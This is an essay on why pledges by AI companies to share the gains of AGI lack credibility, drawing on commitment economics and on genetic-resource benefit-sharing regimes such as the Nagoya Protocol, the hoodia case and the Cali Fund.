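# Making promises to share the gains of advanced AI credible and enforceable

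## Why promises to share future gains are hard to keep

Benefit sharing means that those who gain from a resource or technology pass part of the gain to others. Since the 1980s, governments have agreed to share gains from seabed minerals, plants and virus samples. Several AI companies now raise the prospect of sharing the gains from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that do most economically valuable work better than people.

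OpenAI's 2018 charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" first among its principles and commits the company to using any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all. Google DeepMind describes itself as "working to ensure AI benefits everyone". The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "common good principle" for the whole field in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which says that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. He also suggested that firms write a version of this principle into a contract to give away extreme profits, and he thought the guarantee was valuable to the extent that people could trust it.

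OpenAI has already changed how it describes its aim of sharing AI's benefits. Fortune (2026) found in the company's filings that in 2016 and 2017 OpenAI wanted these benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". By April 2026 the aim was "universal prosperity". OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote in *Our principles* that governments may need to consider new economic models to achieve this, and promised to be open about when and why the company's operating principles change. Two months later, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" in the prosperity AI creates, which is a weaker commitment than a share itself. OpenAI also restructured itself over this period. Still, it would be hard to show from these texts that the company broke its word, because the original wording never fixed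 an amount or a date.

The stakes depend on how concentrated the gains become. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) predicts that labour's share of income will fall steeply as AI improves, and that without redistribution a narrow group, such as the owners of AI labs and data centres, will probably capture the gains. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) finds that AI governance has no systematic mechanisms for sharing these gains.

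### What there is to share

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, sort the possibilities by what changes hands:

- Development resources: data, computing power, technical talent and knowledge of how to train models. States could pool computing power, for instance, much as they pool resources for particle physics at CERN.
- Access to advanced AI systems: applications, programming interfaces or open models, perhaps at lower prices in poorer countries.
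- Financial proceeds: a portion of company profits or of tax revenue, which could travel as cash, as equity or through a global fund.

Some of these transfers are hard to reverse. Engineers keep their training, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. But a company that offers cheap access through its own servers can end the offer at any time. Promises to share financial proceeds look the hardest to keep, since the money exists only later and the recipients may have nothing to withhold if they aren't paid. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in their summary of the same report, rate money as the most flexible benefit for recipients but expect that companies may resist parting with it.

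Dennis and colleagues take seriously the objection that markets will share much of the gains anyway, noting that ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama were already available in most countries when they wrote. This is fair evidence of wide access, but it doesn't show that profits will be shared or that using a chatbot makes people better off.

### How the incentive changes

A promise is a credible commitment if its maker will still have reason to keep it, or be unable to break it, when it falls due. Promises to share a future gain tend to fail this test because they cost far more to keep than to make. A firm that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever earning a $1 trillion profit in a year gives up $100 million in expectation by promising away a tenth of that profit. Once the profit arrives, the same promise costs $100 billion. By then the firm also has more lawyers, more political influence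 and less need of goodwill than when it signed, so it can break the promise more easily.

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that parties need a promise whenever an agreement "leaves any incentive to cheat". A convincing promise can be surprisingly hard to make. A kidnapper who would like to release a prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly swear silence, may find no way to make the oath believable. Schelling's more ordinary example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody can sue will struggle to borrow or sign contracts, so being open to lawsuits is what allows it to make promises at all. By that standard, a company that announces a generous aim but gives no one a claim on it has promised rather little, because it remains free to change course.

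Even a promisor with good intentions can later want to break its promise. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) found that governments that want only what is best for their citizens will still want to abandon their own best plans. Patents are one of the paper's examples. Before an invention exists, the government should promise patent protection so that people invent. Once the invention exists, it is efficient to let everyone use it, so the government does better by breaking its promise. Inventors can anticipate this, and without a binding rule they invest less.

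Suppose that over two periods private people make decisions x₁ and x₂, the government sets policies π₁ and π₂, and welfare S depends on all four. People choose x₁ partly based on what they expect π₂ to be. A government that fixes π₂ in advance takes its effect on x₁ into account. By the second period x₁ is already settled, so a government that waits until then ignores that effect and generally picks a different π₂. Economists call this mismatch time inconsistency. The two choices agree only if π₂ has no influence on x₁, or if changes in x₁ make no difference to S.

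For an AI company, x₁ would be everything others do early on because they trust its promise, such as engineers taking jobs there, donors giving money and legislators putting off a tax. By the time the profits come in, these actions are in the past and no longer give the company a reason to pay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) stresses that Kydland and Prescott's result needs no conflict of interest between government and citizens. The company's case is worse than the one they analysed, because its interests obviously conflict with those of the people it has promised to pay. A state that offers to leave a firm's remaining profits untaxed in return for a voluntary share faces the same problem as one that promises patent protection.

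The usual reply is that reputation enforces such promises, because anyone who defaults will find no partners later. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) tested that idea against the English Crown, which no court could force to pay. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. After a year he paid the interest but refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders had to wait until 1628 for repayment of the principal.

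North and Weingast think that reputation restrains rulers much of the time. It stops working when a ruler is fighting for survival and cares little about being able to borrow later, and it can also fail when a ruler finds a better source of money. Edward I, for example, confiscated the wealth of England's Jews once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. AI companies could plausibly face similar situations. A company that fears losing a race to AGI may discount the future much as a king at war did, and a company with a trillion dollars of profit would have little need for outside investors.

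### A worked example

Suppose a firm owes a share s of its profit W. If it refuses to pay, it suffers a penalty F with probability p, and it loses reputation worth R. A firm that looks only at the money pays if

sW ≤ pF + R

Suppose s is 10 percent, R is $1 billion, and the expected penalty pF is $4 billion (for example, a 40 percent chance of losing $10 billion). Breaking the promise then costs an expected $5 billion, regardless of the profit.

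Suppose a firm has promised to share 10% of its profits, and breaking the promise would cost it $5 billion. It would pay the $2 billion it owes on a profit of $20 billion, but it would default on the $100 billion it owes on a profit of $1 trillion, because paying would cost twenty times as much as defaulting. Defaulting becomes cheaper than paying once profits exceed $50 billion. A long record of payment below that level is therefore weak evidence that the firm would pay at the far higher profits the promises are meant to cover.

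The example is crude, because managers may believe in the promise, and R may grow with the firm, since a very large company has more customers and governments to anger. But with the penalty unchanged, R would have to reach $96 billion for the firm to keep paying at $1 trillion, and the history of royal borrowing gives some reason to expect R to shrink for the largest firms. The probability p could also fall if a richer firm litigates better. If p were 20 percent instead of 40, the firm would stop paying at $30 billion.

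### Three ways out

The penalty F can instead grow with the gain, as a multiple k of the unpaid debt. The firm then pays at every level of profit, even with no reputation to lose, so long as p times k is at least 1. With a 40 percent chance of enforcement, the penalty has to be at least two and a half times the debt. If a court only orders the firm to hand over what it owed (k = 1), a firm that defaults keeps the money six times in ten. In the example, it stops paying at about $17 billion, sooner than under the fixed penalty. Common-law courts often refuse to enforce contract terms that punish a party far beyond the other side's loss, so a multiple this large may have to come from a statute.

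In an **advance transfer**, the firm hands over an asset, such as shares or money in trust, before the gain arrives. If it has already given away shares that carry 9.5 percent of its profit, and cannot later dilute them, it owes only another half a percent. On $1 trillion of profit, that is $5 billion, which the original penalty is just enough to secure.

Giving a hostage is a similar way to make a promise credible. Schelling recalls that parties to a bargain once exchanged people as hostages. The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to business contracts, where a party posts something valuable that it loses if it breaks the contract. His general advice, which North and Weingast quote, is to "give and receive 'credible commitments'" at the outset instead of responding to opportunism with opportunism later. The firm in the example would have to post a hostage worth $95 billion, which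 no young company has. Shares avoid this problem because their value rises with the gain.

Schelling also suggests dividing a large promise into small pieces. Two people who each agree to send the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does may both hold back, but if they take turns making small contributions, neither risks more than one small contribution at a time. A firm could likewise transfer some shares each year in exchange for something it wants at the time. This method suits gains that build up slowly, because there is little time for steps if most of the profit arrives at once.

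**Control by a third party.** The promisor can also give someone else control over whether the promise is kept. After the revolution of 1688, the English king needed Parliament's assent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament earmarked new taxes to pay the interest on long-term loans. From 1694 the government borrowed through the Bank of England. If the government had stopped paying interest, the Bank would have had to stop its own payments, so a default on old loans would have cut off new ones. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to £16.7 million in 1697. A war with France explains much of the government's wish to borrow, but earlier kings had also wanted money badly and had resorted to forced loans because they could not borrow on terms they would accept.

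Parliament represented the owners of wealth, including lenders, and this may matter more than its veto power. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, revises North and Weingast on this point, arguing that additional veto holders may or may not make a government more credible, depending on how partisan interests line up. A board or agency that can stop a firm from breaking its promise is of little use to the recipients if it shares the firm's interests.

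A trustee appointed to enforce a promise can also be bought off. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000, which ought to settle the price. But the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. Similarly, a firm that owes $100 billion could offer its trustee $10 billion to drop the claim and still save $90 billion. Schelling's remedies are to make the commitment to so many parties that no one can bring them all together, or to use an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating.

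Any of these devices is easier to install early, for the same reason that early promises are easy to make. In an interview with Conn (2017), *Joshua Greene Interview*, the psychologist Joshua Greene argued that because nobody yet knows which firm or country will get the power first, this is the time to set expectations, "before anyone has a very strong, selfish interest in flouting it". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise warns that some opportunities exist only while this "veil of ignorance" lasts. Greene was talking about norms and culture, and conceded that the principles under discussion had no legal force. A norm raises R, which was the smallest number in the example.

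### Seven questions to ask of a sharing promise

The same few questions apply to a treaty on plant samples and to a company's pledge about AGI. Applied to the text of OpenAI's 2018 charter, they give thin answers:

| Question | Answer in the charter |
|---|---|
| Who promises? | OpenAI |
| To whom? | Humanity |
| What is the trigger, the event that makes the duty fall due? | OpenAI gains influence over AGI's deployment |
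| What is the contribution base, the quantity from which the share is calculated? | None |
| Who monitors? | Nobody in particular |
| Who has standing, the legal right to bring a case? | Nobody in particular |
| What does a breach cost? | Nothing specified |

Morgera (2017), in *Fair and equitable benefit-sharing*, finds duties in international law to share benefits between states, from a state to a community on its territory, from companies to communities, and within communities. These benefits can be money, training, research results or a role in developing the product.

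The trigger and the base together determine sW, the amount due. Leaving them to be settled later is risky. In the 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea, states agreed to share the gains from mining the deep seabed, but Morgera reported, in a paper revised in 2018, that they had yet to develop precise rules for doing so. Schelling describes a smaller case from 1950, when the American agency in charge of Marshall Plan aid announced that it would give more to countries with sound policies and less to the others. Because the agency had never set the base figures, no one could have checked afterwards whether it had raised or cut a country's aid, and the plan was hard to believe.

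Monitoring is also weak when the duty is vague. Schelling notes that if a country agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible", nobody can measure compliance, and the parties do better to name a specific increase, even an arbitrary one. A pledge to use one's influence for the benefit of all is vague in the same way. A pledge to share profit is easier to measure, but the firm that owes the share also keeps the accounts.

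Standing, the right to bring a case, directly affects p, the chance of a penalty. Even if a monitor fully documents a breach, p is zero if no one has standing and no authority can withhold something the firm needs, however large the penalty is on paper. The firm in the example would then have only its $1 billion of reputation at stake, and would stop paying once its profit passed $10 billion.

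## The Nagoya Protocol: paying for genetic resources by bilateral contract

A drug company that wants to study a rainforest plant can promise the plant's home country a royalty on any medicine that results. This promise is far more definite than OpenAI's charter because it has a named recipient, a trigger, a percentage and usually a court that can hear a complaint. Since the 1990s, governments have built a treaty system around contracts like this. Lawyers call the arrangement access and benefit-sharing (ABS). A user gets access to a resource, such as a plant or virus sample, in return for a share of the resulting benefits.

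Governments adopted the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) in 1992. It has 196 member states, or Parties, and its aims are conservation, sustainable use and the fair sharing of benefits from genetic resources (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 27 July*, 2026). At the time, companies were patenting genetic resources, and developing countries wanted a portion of the proceeds (Christine Frison and Elsa Tsioumani, in Lawson, Rourke and Humphries, *Access and Benefit Sharing of Genetic Resources, Information and Traditional Knowledge*, 2023). According to *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines* (Lawson, Englezos and Rourke, 2025), a deal between Costa Rica's National Biodiversity Institute and the American drug company Merck inspired the Convention. Merck paid money and transferred technology in return for permission to search Costa Rica's rainforests for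 active chemicals.

Developing countries also wanted the states where companies do their research to police those companies. The Nagoya Protocol, which governments agreed in 2010 and took effect in 2014, added some duties of that kind. It has 142 Parties, but the United States, home to much of the world's drug and biotechnology industry, has ratified neither the Protocol nor the Convention.

### From consent to checkpoint

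A transaction under the Protocol runs roughly like this:

1. The user asks the provider country for prior informed consent, meaning that the country agrees in advance and knows what the user plans to do. Where indigenous peoples or local communities have rights over the resource, or hold knowledge about it, the user needs their consent too.
2. The two sides negotiate "mutually agreed terms", a contract that sets the payments and often covers patents, reporting and disputes. One Ethiopian agreement gave the country $50,000 up front, a $2,000 annual licence fee and 3.5 percent of net profits.
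3. The provider country issues a permit. When it publishes the permit in the Protocol's online register, the ABS Clearing-House, the permit becomes a certificate that the user can show abroad.
4. In the country where the research takes place, the user gives information about the resource to a checkpoint. This might be a patent office, a research funder or a medicines agency. The checkpoint then sends a notice, called a checkpoint communiqué, back to the provider country.
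5. If the user doesn't pay, the provider can sue under the contract or go to arbitration.

The permit office is an enforcement point, a place where an authority can withhold something the promisor needs. It has the most power before the sample leaves the country, when nobody knows what the sample is worth. By the time a product sells, the company already has the sample. Checkpoints are supposed to provide a second enforcement point years later, in a country the company cannot easily leave.

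The European Union has gone furthest with this. Its Regulation 511/2014 requires users to "exercise due diligence" to check that they obtained their material lawfully and share the benefits as agreed. Authorities in every member state collect declarations from researchers working in the EU and again at the final stage of product development.

The second enforcement point barely exists in most of the world. The CBD Secretariat's *Analysis of information from the national reports and other sources* (2026) counts about 24,253 permits but only 6,269 published certificates and 371 checkpoint communiqués from just 15 Parties. These numbers wouldn't be expected to match, because many of the permits cover non-commercial research and some are ordinary export permits. But fewer than half the Parties have set up a checkpoint, and only 33 have one that has collected any information from users.

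Penalties are rarer still. Germany fined users in two cases, and in its other cases the users later produced the missing consent and contract papers. The United Kingdom sent 12 advisory letters. German officials sometimes wrote to a provider country to ask whether its law applied, got no reply, and had to drop the case. 83 Parties say their legal systems offer recourse in contract disputes, but the Secretariat finds little experience of anyone using it. In August 2026 negotiators were still discussing a draft decision that urged Parties to "fully operationalize their checkpoints" (quoted in a statement on the review by an indigenous peoples' forum, IIFB 2026). The chance of a penalty, p in the earlier worked example, looks very low.

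### Hoodia and the San

Hoodia is a succulent plant that the San of southern Africa have long eaten to hold off hunger and thirst. The hoodia contract predates the Protocol, but it is the kind of contract the Protocol later built on, and the money is unusually easy to trace.

The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR), a South African state body, began studying hoodia in a 1963 project on edible wild plants, after colonial botanists had published what the San knew. In 1995 it patented the use of the plant's appetite-suppressing ingredient without the San's consent, and in 1998 it licensed the patent to Phytopharm, a British company. CBD's case study *The Commercial Development of Hoodia* reports that the CSIR asked the environment ministry for permission to make a bioprospecting deal. The ministry replied that no law covered the matter and suggested using a contract. Nobody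 informed the San, and according to a newspaper report, the CSIR had told Phytopharm that the San, who number about 100,000, "no longer existed".

In 2001 two campaigning organisations alerted the foreign press, and the bad publicity, rather than any legal duty, led the CSIR to negotiate. The San could have challenged the patent, and they found the idea of owning life abhorrent, but they were poor and chose a share of the royalties instead. In a memorandum of February 2002 the CSIR recognised the San as the originators of the knowledge, and the San accepted that they had no claim to co-own the patent.

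The final agreement followed in March 2003. According to WIPO's *Leveraging Economic Growth through Benefit Sharing*, the San would receive 8 percent of the milestone payments that the CSIR got from its licensee during clinical development, and 6 percent of the CSIR's royalties on sales. The San's share was therefore based on the CSIR's income, which is much smaller than sales. Pfizer, which had taken a licence from Phytopharm, hoped for a $1 billion market. If the CSIR had earned a hypothetical 5 percent royalty on sales of that size, the San would have received $3 million, or 0.3 percent of sales.

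SouthAfrica.info's *Indigenous plant benefits San* reported at the time that the San expected milestone payments of 8 to 12 million rand over four years. Their trust received its first money in 2005, according to UCT News' *EEU expertise for touchstone project*. SciDev.Net's *San people's cactus drug dropped by Phytopharm* (2010) reported that they had received about 500,000 rand in all, roughly $73,000, by December 2010. That is 4 to 6 percent of what they had expected from milestones alone.

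The money stalled because development of the product stalled. Pfizer closed the division working on natural compounds and withdrew. Unilever, the consumer goods company, took over in 2004 and planted some 300 hectares of hoodia for a slimming food. It then found in trials that the compound had adverse effects, such as raising blood pressure. Jeremy (2008), in *Unilever gives up on hoodia, but Phytopharm remains optimistic*, relays a press report that Unilever had abandoned the project. In November 2010 Phytopharm handed its rights back to the CSIR. The San could end up with so little without any of these companies breaking the agreement. Their lawyer pointed out that they were still entitled to 6 percent of any royalties, but there were no royalties to share.

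Other people did make money from hoodia, and by 2006 traders were selling more than 600 tons of the raw plant a year, much of it illegally harvested, for use in diet bars, pills and drinks. Many of the products implied a link with the San, who got nothing from them. A bilateral promise binds only those who make it, and because the CSIR's patent covered the extract, anyone could grind up the plant and sell the powder without signing a contract. The San later reached a separate agreement with commercial growers that covered some of this trade.

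### What governments have received

For the Protocol's first decade, nobody could say how much money such contracts had produced. Governments published their first full national reports in 2026, and two groups have added up the figures. Van Vooren and Gevrenova, of the law firm Covington & Burling, reviewed 103 reports and found that 22 of the 65 countries with ABS laws had received money, about $54 million in total. They advise drug, food and cosmetics companies, and Van Vooren represents industry on the steering committee of a UN biodiversity fund, so their interpretation deserves some caution. But the total looks sound, because the CBD Secretariat arrived at $53 million using reports from 96 Parties and some other filings.

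Van Vooren and Gevrenova also worked out how long each country had been counting:

| Country | Receipts reported | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | $35.1 million | 8 years 2 months | $4.2 million |
| Costa Rica | $5.3 million | 7 years 2 months | $742,000 |
| South Africa | $4.6 million | 7 years 8 months | $600,000 |
| Indonesia | $2.4 million | 7 years | $340,000 |
| Brazil | $2.0 million | 25 years | $80,000 |
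| All 22 countries | $54 million | 8.5 years on average | $6.2 million |

The total slightly overstates the Protocol's results because Brazil's figure starts long before the Protocol took effect. Divided among all 65 countries with ABS laws, the annual average is $96,000 each. Ethiopia reported $71,022 for the whole country, about what the San received from a failed slimming product, although exchange rates have reduced the Ethiopian figure.

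The 21 countries other than India together received about $2 million a year, and much of India's money has little to do with foreign laboratories. Its largest source is red sanders, a valuable timber tree that the state sells at auction and allows growers to export. *Access and Benefit Sharing*, from the UN biodiversity finance programme BIOFIN, reports that red sanders accounted for over ₹101 crore of the roughly ₹127 crore (about $14 million) that India's biodiversity authority had paid out by the end of 2025. About a fifth of India's receipts came from Indian firms through state-level boards, based on national report figures quoted by ThePrint. In 2025–26 the seed industry paid the most, followed by traditional medicine, according to News On AIR (2026).

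India therefore shows that a state can collect payments when they are triggered by a sale on its own territory and its own officials control the trade. This is closer to a levy on timber than to a royalty from a foreign drug company. But India had passed on only about half of the money when it reported, and it also stated that it has no indigenous peoples or local communities. *Indigenous communities missing in India's report on access and benefit sharing* (Mongabay-India, 2026), written by lawyers, objects that this answer let the government skip the questions about those communities' rights.

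In the CBD Secretariat's data, 22 Parties had received access fees or other up-front payments for genetic resources, while only 12 had received milestone payments, royalties or licence fees. These figures count countries, not dollars, but they fit the problem of credible commitment, because users pay access fees while they still need the permit. More Parties, 59 in all, reported non-monetary benefits, mostly research results, joint publications and training. In Malawi, for instance, foreign partners trained researchers in genomic analysis and paid for several doctorates. Partners can deliver these benefits during the research, without waiting for a product.

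### Why the sums are so small

Poor reporting accounts for some of the gap. Of the 28 Parties that said they had received money, only 23 gave amounts. South Korea keeps its figures secret to protect companies, South Africa leaves out what firms pay directly to harvesters, and many governments have no system for tracking payments. But even if each of the five Parties that gave no amount had received as much as Costa Rica, the second-highest earner, the total would rise to about $80 million, or a little over $9 million a year. Better reporting would probably not close much of the gap, unless large private payments are going unrecorded.

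Low commercial value explains more of the small receipts. Most permits cover research with no commercial purpose, and most compounds that do attract a company fail, as hoodia did. The CBD Secretariat notes that benefits may take years or even decades to arrive. Costa Rica, the country of the Merck deal, reported that its pharmaceutical agreements of the 1990s never brought significant benefits. It has since turned to cosmetics, herbal medicines and supplements, which reach the market sooner. Receipts would probably be small even if every user kept every promise. A few of the contracts now in force could still pay off, so the 2026 figures may understate what they eventually bring in.

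Transaction costs make a modest return worse. Van Vooren and Gevrenova put the cost of complying with ABS laws at several hundred thousand to several million dollars a year for one large company, and above $10 million for a few outliers. By that estimate, each outlier spends more on compliance than all 22 governments receive together. Van Vooren and Gevrenova base the estimate on their own legal practice and name no companies. Their firm sells advice on ABS compliance, and they favour replacing bilateral contracts with a multilateral system. Even without the outliers, though, twenty companies spending $1 million each would spend three times what the governments receive.

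Governments' reports support the lawyers on this point. A third of the reporting governments have less than one full-time employee working on the subject, and users complain that rules differ from country to country and that officials answer slowly. The United Kingdom built a software tool to work out which of 62,973 research projects might fall under the Protocol, because its staff could not have read them all. Peru set the price for traditional knowledge at 15 percent of net sales. Users found this too high, and Peru thinks it may have made agreements harder to reach. A company facing long negotiations over a plant that is unlikely to earn anything may choose another plant.

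The remaining suspicion is that companies use genetic resources without paying. Van Vooren and Gevrenova reject this, citing the sums their clients spend on compliance. Their clients' spending is reasonable evidence about multinationals that hire specialist lawyers, but not about the traders who sold hoodia powder. Only 19 Parties said they had dealt with cases of non-compliance, and the CBD Secretariat calls the known level very low. But with so few working checkpoints, most violations would go undetected.

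A user can also avoid paying without breaking any law. Twenty-one Parties have decided not to require consent for access to their genetic resources, and others exempt certain collections. Costa Rica, for example, requires no consent for samples of uncertain origin from collections that existed before April 2007. In *Researchers caution that biodiversity benefit-sharing needs a radically new approach* (2023), Michael Halewood, who studies crop gene banks, says that ABS systems fail under their own administrative burden and are "pretty easy to avoid" for anyone who gets material from an unregulated source. Low value and long delays probably explain most of the shortfall, but the national reports can't show how much avoidance adds, because most of the monitoring that would detect it is missing.

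### When users no longer need the sample

The Protocol's entire procedure starts when someone asks for a physical sample. Digital sequence information (DSI) is genetic data stored in databases. People can use it without the sample, so they don't have to make that request.

Suppose a university biologist collects a soil microbe in Cameroon under a permit for non-commercial research and sequences its DNA. To publish the work, the biologist will usually have to upload the sequence to a public database. A company on another continent downloads the sequence, has the gene synthesized, inserts it into yeast and sells the enzyme the yeast produces. The company has not asked Cameroon for permission or signed a contract. The biologist's contract may forbid commercial use, but Lawson and colleagues explain that such contracts do not bind third parties.

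The databases are open, as their founders intended. A collaboration between public databases in the United States, Europe and Japan connects more than 700 others around the world, and its policy is free access with no restrictions on use. Most life science journals make uploading data a condition of publication. Scientists in poorer countries can use the data too, which Frison and Tsioumani count as an important benefit in itself, provided those scientists have the means to analyse it.

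Governments disagree about whether the Protocol covers sequences. Some developed countries argue that the treaties define genetic resources as genetic "material", which leaves out information. Developing countries reply that this reading would make the Protocol obsolete. José Esquinas, a former UN official for crop genetic resources, compares a genetic resource to a book, which remains the same book in paper or electronic form. Some countries have settled the matter by covering sequence data in their own laws, including 14 of the 22 that reported receiving money.

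Such laws help only if a country can prove which sequence went into which product. Provenance tracking can follow a resource forward from its provider or trace a product back to its source. Lawson and colleagues looked at the main ABS regimes and found that none had settled on a way of doing either. Sequences are harder to track than physical samples because a sequence costs almost nothing to copy and every copy is as good as the original.

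A perfect record of downloads would not solve the problem either, because the value of sequence data usually comes from comparing many sequences. If a company compared 100,000 sequences from 80 countries to design one enzyme, all 80 countries would have a claim, and there would be no obvious way to divide the money among them.

Machine learning weakens the link further. When developers train a model on genetic data, each sequence slightly adjusts the model's parameters, and those adjustments influence every later prediction. But nothing connects a particular sequence to a product that someone designs with the model. Lawson and colleagues suggest that more explainable models might partly help, though they concede that most models cannot be explained in this way.

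In 2022 the CBD's Parties formally recognised that tracking and tracing all digital sequence information "is not practical". A duty to share a company's whole profit, like the one in the worked example, would not require tracing, because it would apply whichever input produced the gain. The Parties have moved some way in that direction with the Cali Fund, a common pool for payments from companies that use sequence data.

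## Common funds for genetic resources: the Plant Treaty, the Cali Fund and the High Seas Treaty

Users pay into a common fund, and a governing body distributes the money by a formula. Nobody has to prove whose sample led to which product, and companies don't have to negotiate with eighty governments. Countries have agreed on three such funds for genetic resources. The Plant Treaty charges breeders on sales of certain seeds, the Cali Fund asks large companies for a share of their profit or revenue, and the High Seas Treaty charges the governments of richer members whether or not anyone has found anything useful.

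### Seeds on standard terms

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, took effect in 2004. Crops suit a common pool because farmers and breeders have moved them across borders for centuries, and one modern wheat variety can have ancestors from many countries. Member governments agreed to share samples of 64 crops and forage plants from their public collections. Anyone who wants a sample for research, breeding or training signs the same contract, the Standard Material Transfer Agreement, instead of negotiating terms.

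A breeder who sells a variety containing material from the pool must pay only if they stop others from using that variety for further research and breeding, as a patent usually does. Otherwise, payment is voluntary. The compulsory payment is 1.1 percent of sales less a 30 percent deduction, which comes to 0.77 percent.

Many seed companies rely on plant breeders' rights instead of patents. These rights stop rivals from selling a variety but generally let them breed from it. A company with $100 million in sales of a patented variety would owe $770,000, while a company with the same sales under breeders' rights would owe nothing. The rule makes sense because other breeders benefit from an open variety. But it also lets a company earn a great deal from the pool without ever owing a payment.

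The contract also has a simpler option, under which a breeder pays 0.5 percent on all its sales of a crop for ten years, regardless of how it protects its varieties. No one would then need to trace samples into particular varieties. Breeders have little reason to choose this option, because it would replace a payment they may never owe with one they certainly would.

The Plant Treaty handles standing, the right to bring a claim, better than most sharing arrangements. The seed bank that supplied a sample may lack the money or interest to pursue a payment years later, so the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization can act as a "third party beneficiary" for the whole pool. It can request documents and take a breeder to arbitration, though this power matters little as long as few breeders owe anything.

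The first sizeable payment from seed sales came in 2018, fourteen years after the treaty took effect, when the Dutch vegetable seed company Nunhems paid about $119,000. Part of the delay is because a new variety can take a decade or more to breed. Breeders can also use their own collections or samples they obtained outside the treaty. Governments have supplied most of the fund's money. Norway, for example, pledged a yearly contribution equal to 0.1 percent of the value of seed sold in the country.

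Governments began negotiating a fix in 2013. The main idea was a subscription under which a seed company would pay a small percentage of all its seed sales every year for access to the whole pool. The talks collapsed in Rome in November 2019, largely because governments could not agree on whether companies should also pay for using digital sequence information. Governments reopened the talks in 2022.

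### Why genetic data needed its own fund

A benefit-sharing contract for physical samples can fail to cover use of their genetic sequences. *"Just" Sharing* (Bagley 2022) traces an Ebola drug to a virus from a survivor of the 2014 outbreak in Guinea. A German institute required anyone who wanted the physical virus to sign an agreement affirming that they would need to negotiate benefit-sharing with Guinea for any commercial product. But the institute also uploaded the virus's genetic sequence to a public database without this condition. Regeneron, an American drug company, used the sequence in developing a treatment that US regulators approved in October 2020.

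Regeneron owed Guinea neither money nor cheap doses because the United States has not joined the Convention on Biological Diversity and Guinea had no national law on benefit-sharing. The American government had committed over $400 million to the drug's research and development. It bought all the doses Regeneron could make and later agreed to donate some to the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

Stricter terms on the database would have helped only Guinea, even though the researchers also needed other sequences to work out which part of the virus to target. Bagley therefore argues for a common mechanism that collects money from users and leaves the databases open.

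### What the Cali Fund asks for

The Convention's members meet every two years at a conference of the parties, or COP. At COP16 in Cali, Colombia, in November 2024, they agreed to create a fund along these lines, and it opened in February 2025. It is aimed at large companies in drugs, cosmetics, biotechnology, plant and animal breeding, and other sectors that depend on genetic data. A company counts as large if it exceeds two of three thresholds: $20 million in assets, $50 million in sales and $5 million in profit. Universities and public databases don't have to pay.

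The indicative rate is 1 percent of profit or 0.1 percent of revenue. The two are equal for a company with a profit margin of 10 percent. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, they work out as follows:

| Profit margin | 1% of profit | 0.1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $2 million | $10 million |
| 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| 30% | $30 million | $10 million |

If companies pick whichever is cheaper, a company with revenue R and margin m pays the smaller of 0.01mR and 0.001R. A thin-margin business would pay based on profit, and would owe nothing in a year when it makes a loss. A drug company with a 30 percent margin would pay based on revenue, which comes to a third of 1 percent of its profit. The choice spares struggling firms, but above a 10 percent margin, the share of profit a company pays falls as it becomes more profitable.

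Neither rate depends on which sequences a company used or where they came from, so the fund avoids the tracing problem that defeats bilateral contracts for data. The fund would also pay out by formula, so Guinea would receive a share whether or not a Guinean virus had led to a drug. But that share would be money, and in an epidemic Guinea might need doses more.

All of this is voluntary. Under the founding decision, large users "should" contribute, a word diplomats choose when they don't want to create a duty. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the mechanism as having "non-binding elements". The decision invites governments to make payment compulsory, or reward it, through their own laws. But Pakhi Das of the campaign group Plant-for-the-Planet told AFP that no country had passed or was discussing a law to encourage contributions (*Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?*,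 The Straits Times, 2026).

### $7,085

The fund's designers had said it might raise $1 billion a year. By 20 October 2026, about twenty months after it opened, it had received $7,085. According to the Straits Times, the British company Prozomix gave $5,000, the Belgian company E-BIOM gave $1,085, and the British company TierraViva AI gave $1,000. Two other companies had pledged a total of $3,571.

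At 0.1 percent of revenue, $7,085 is the contribution due on sales of about $7 million, so either the three contributors are very small or they paid less than the indicative rate. TierraViva AI was a startup that had just begun operating. The fund seems to have attracted a few small firms that may not have been expected to pay at all, and none of the large firms it was designed for.

This is roughly what we would expect from the earlier worked example. There is no penalty for not paying, so a firm that looks only at the money weighs its contribution against the damage to its reputation if it refuses. A company with $10 billion in revenue would be spending $10 million to avoid criticism that few of its customers will hear. Critics also have no special reason to single it out when hundreds of other companies haven't paid either.

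Companies give other reasons:

- **Paying twice.** A contributor should get a certificate showing that it has shared its benefits. Companies want national authorities to accept the certificate too, so that they don't owe money again under a country's own law.
- **Unclear scope.** Guilherme Cintra, of the drug industry's international federation, says the mechanism overlaps with existing law and rests on "inaccurate assumptions" about how companies use data to discover medicines.
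- **Rivals who don't pay.** Juliette Landry, of the French think tank IDDRI, says a company may well ask why it should contribute when its competitors don't.
- **Use of the money.** Vishaish Uppal, of WWF-India, says the main obstacle companies raise is the lack of safeguards on how the fund will spend their contributions.

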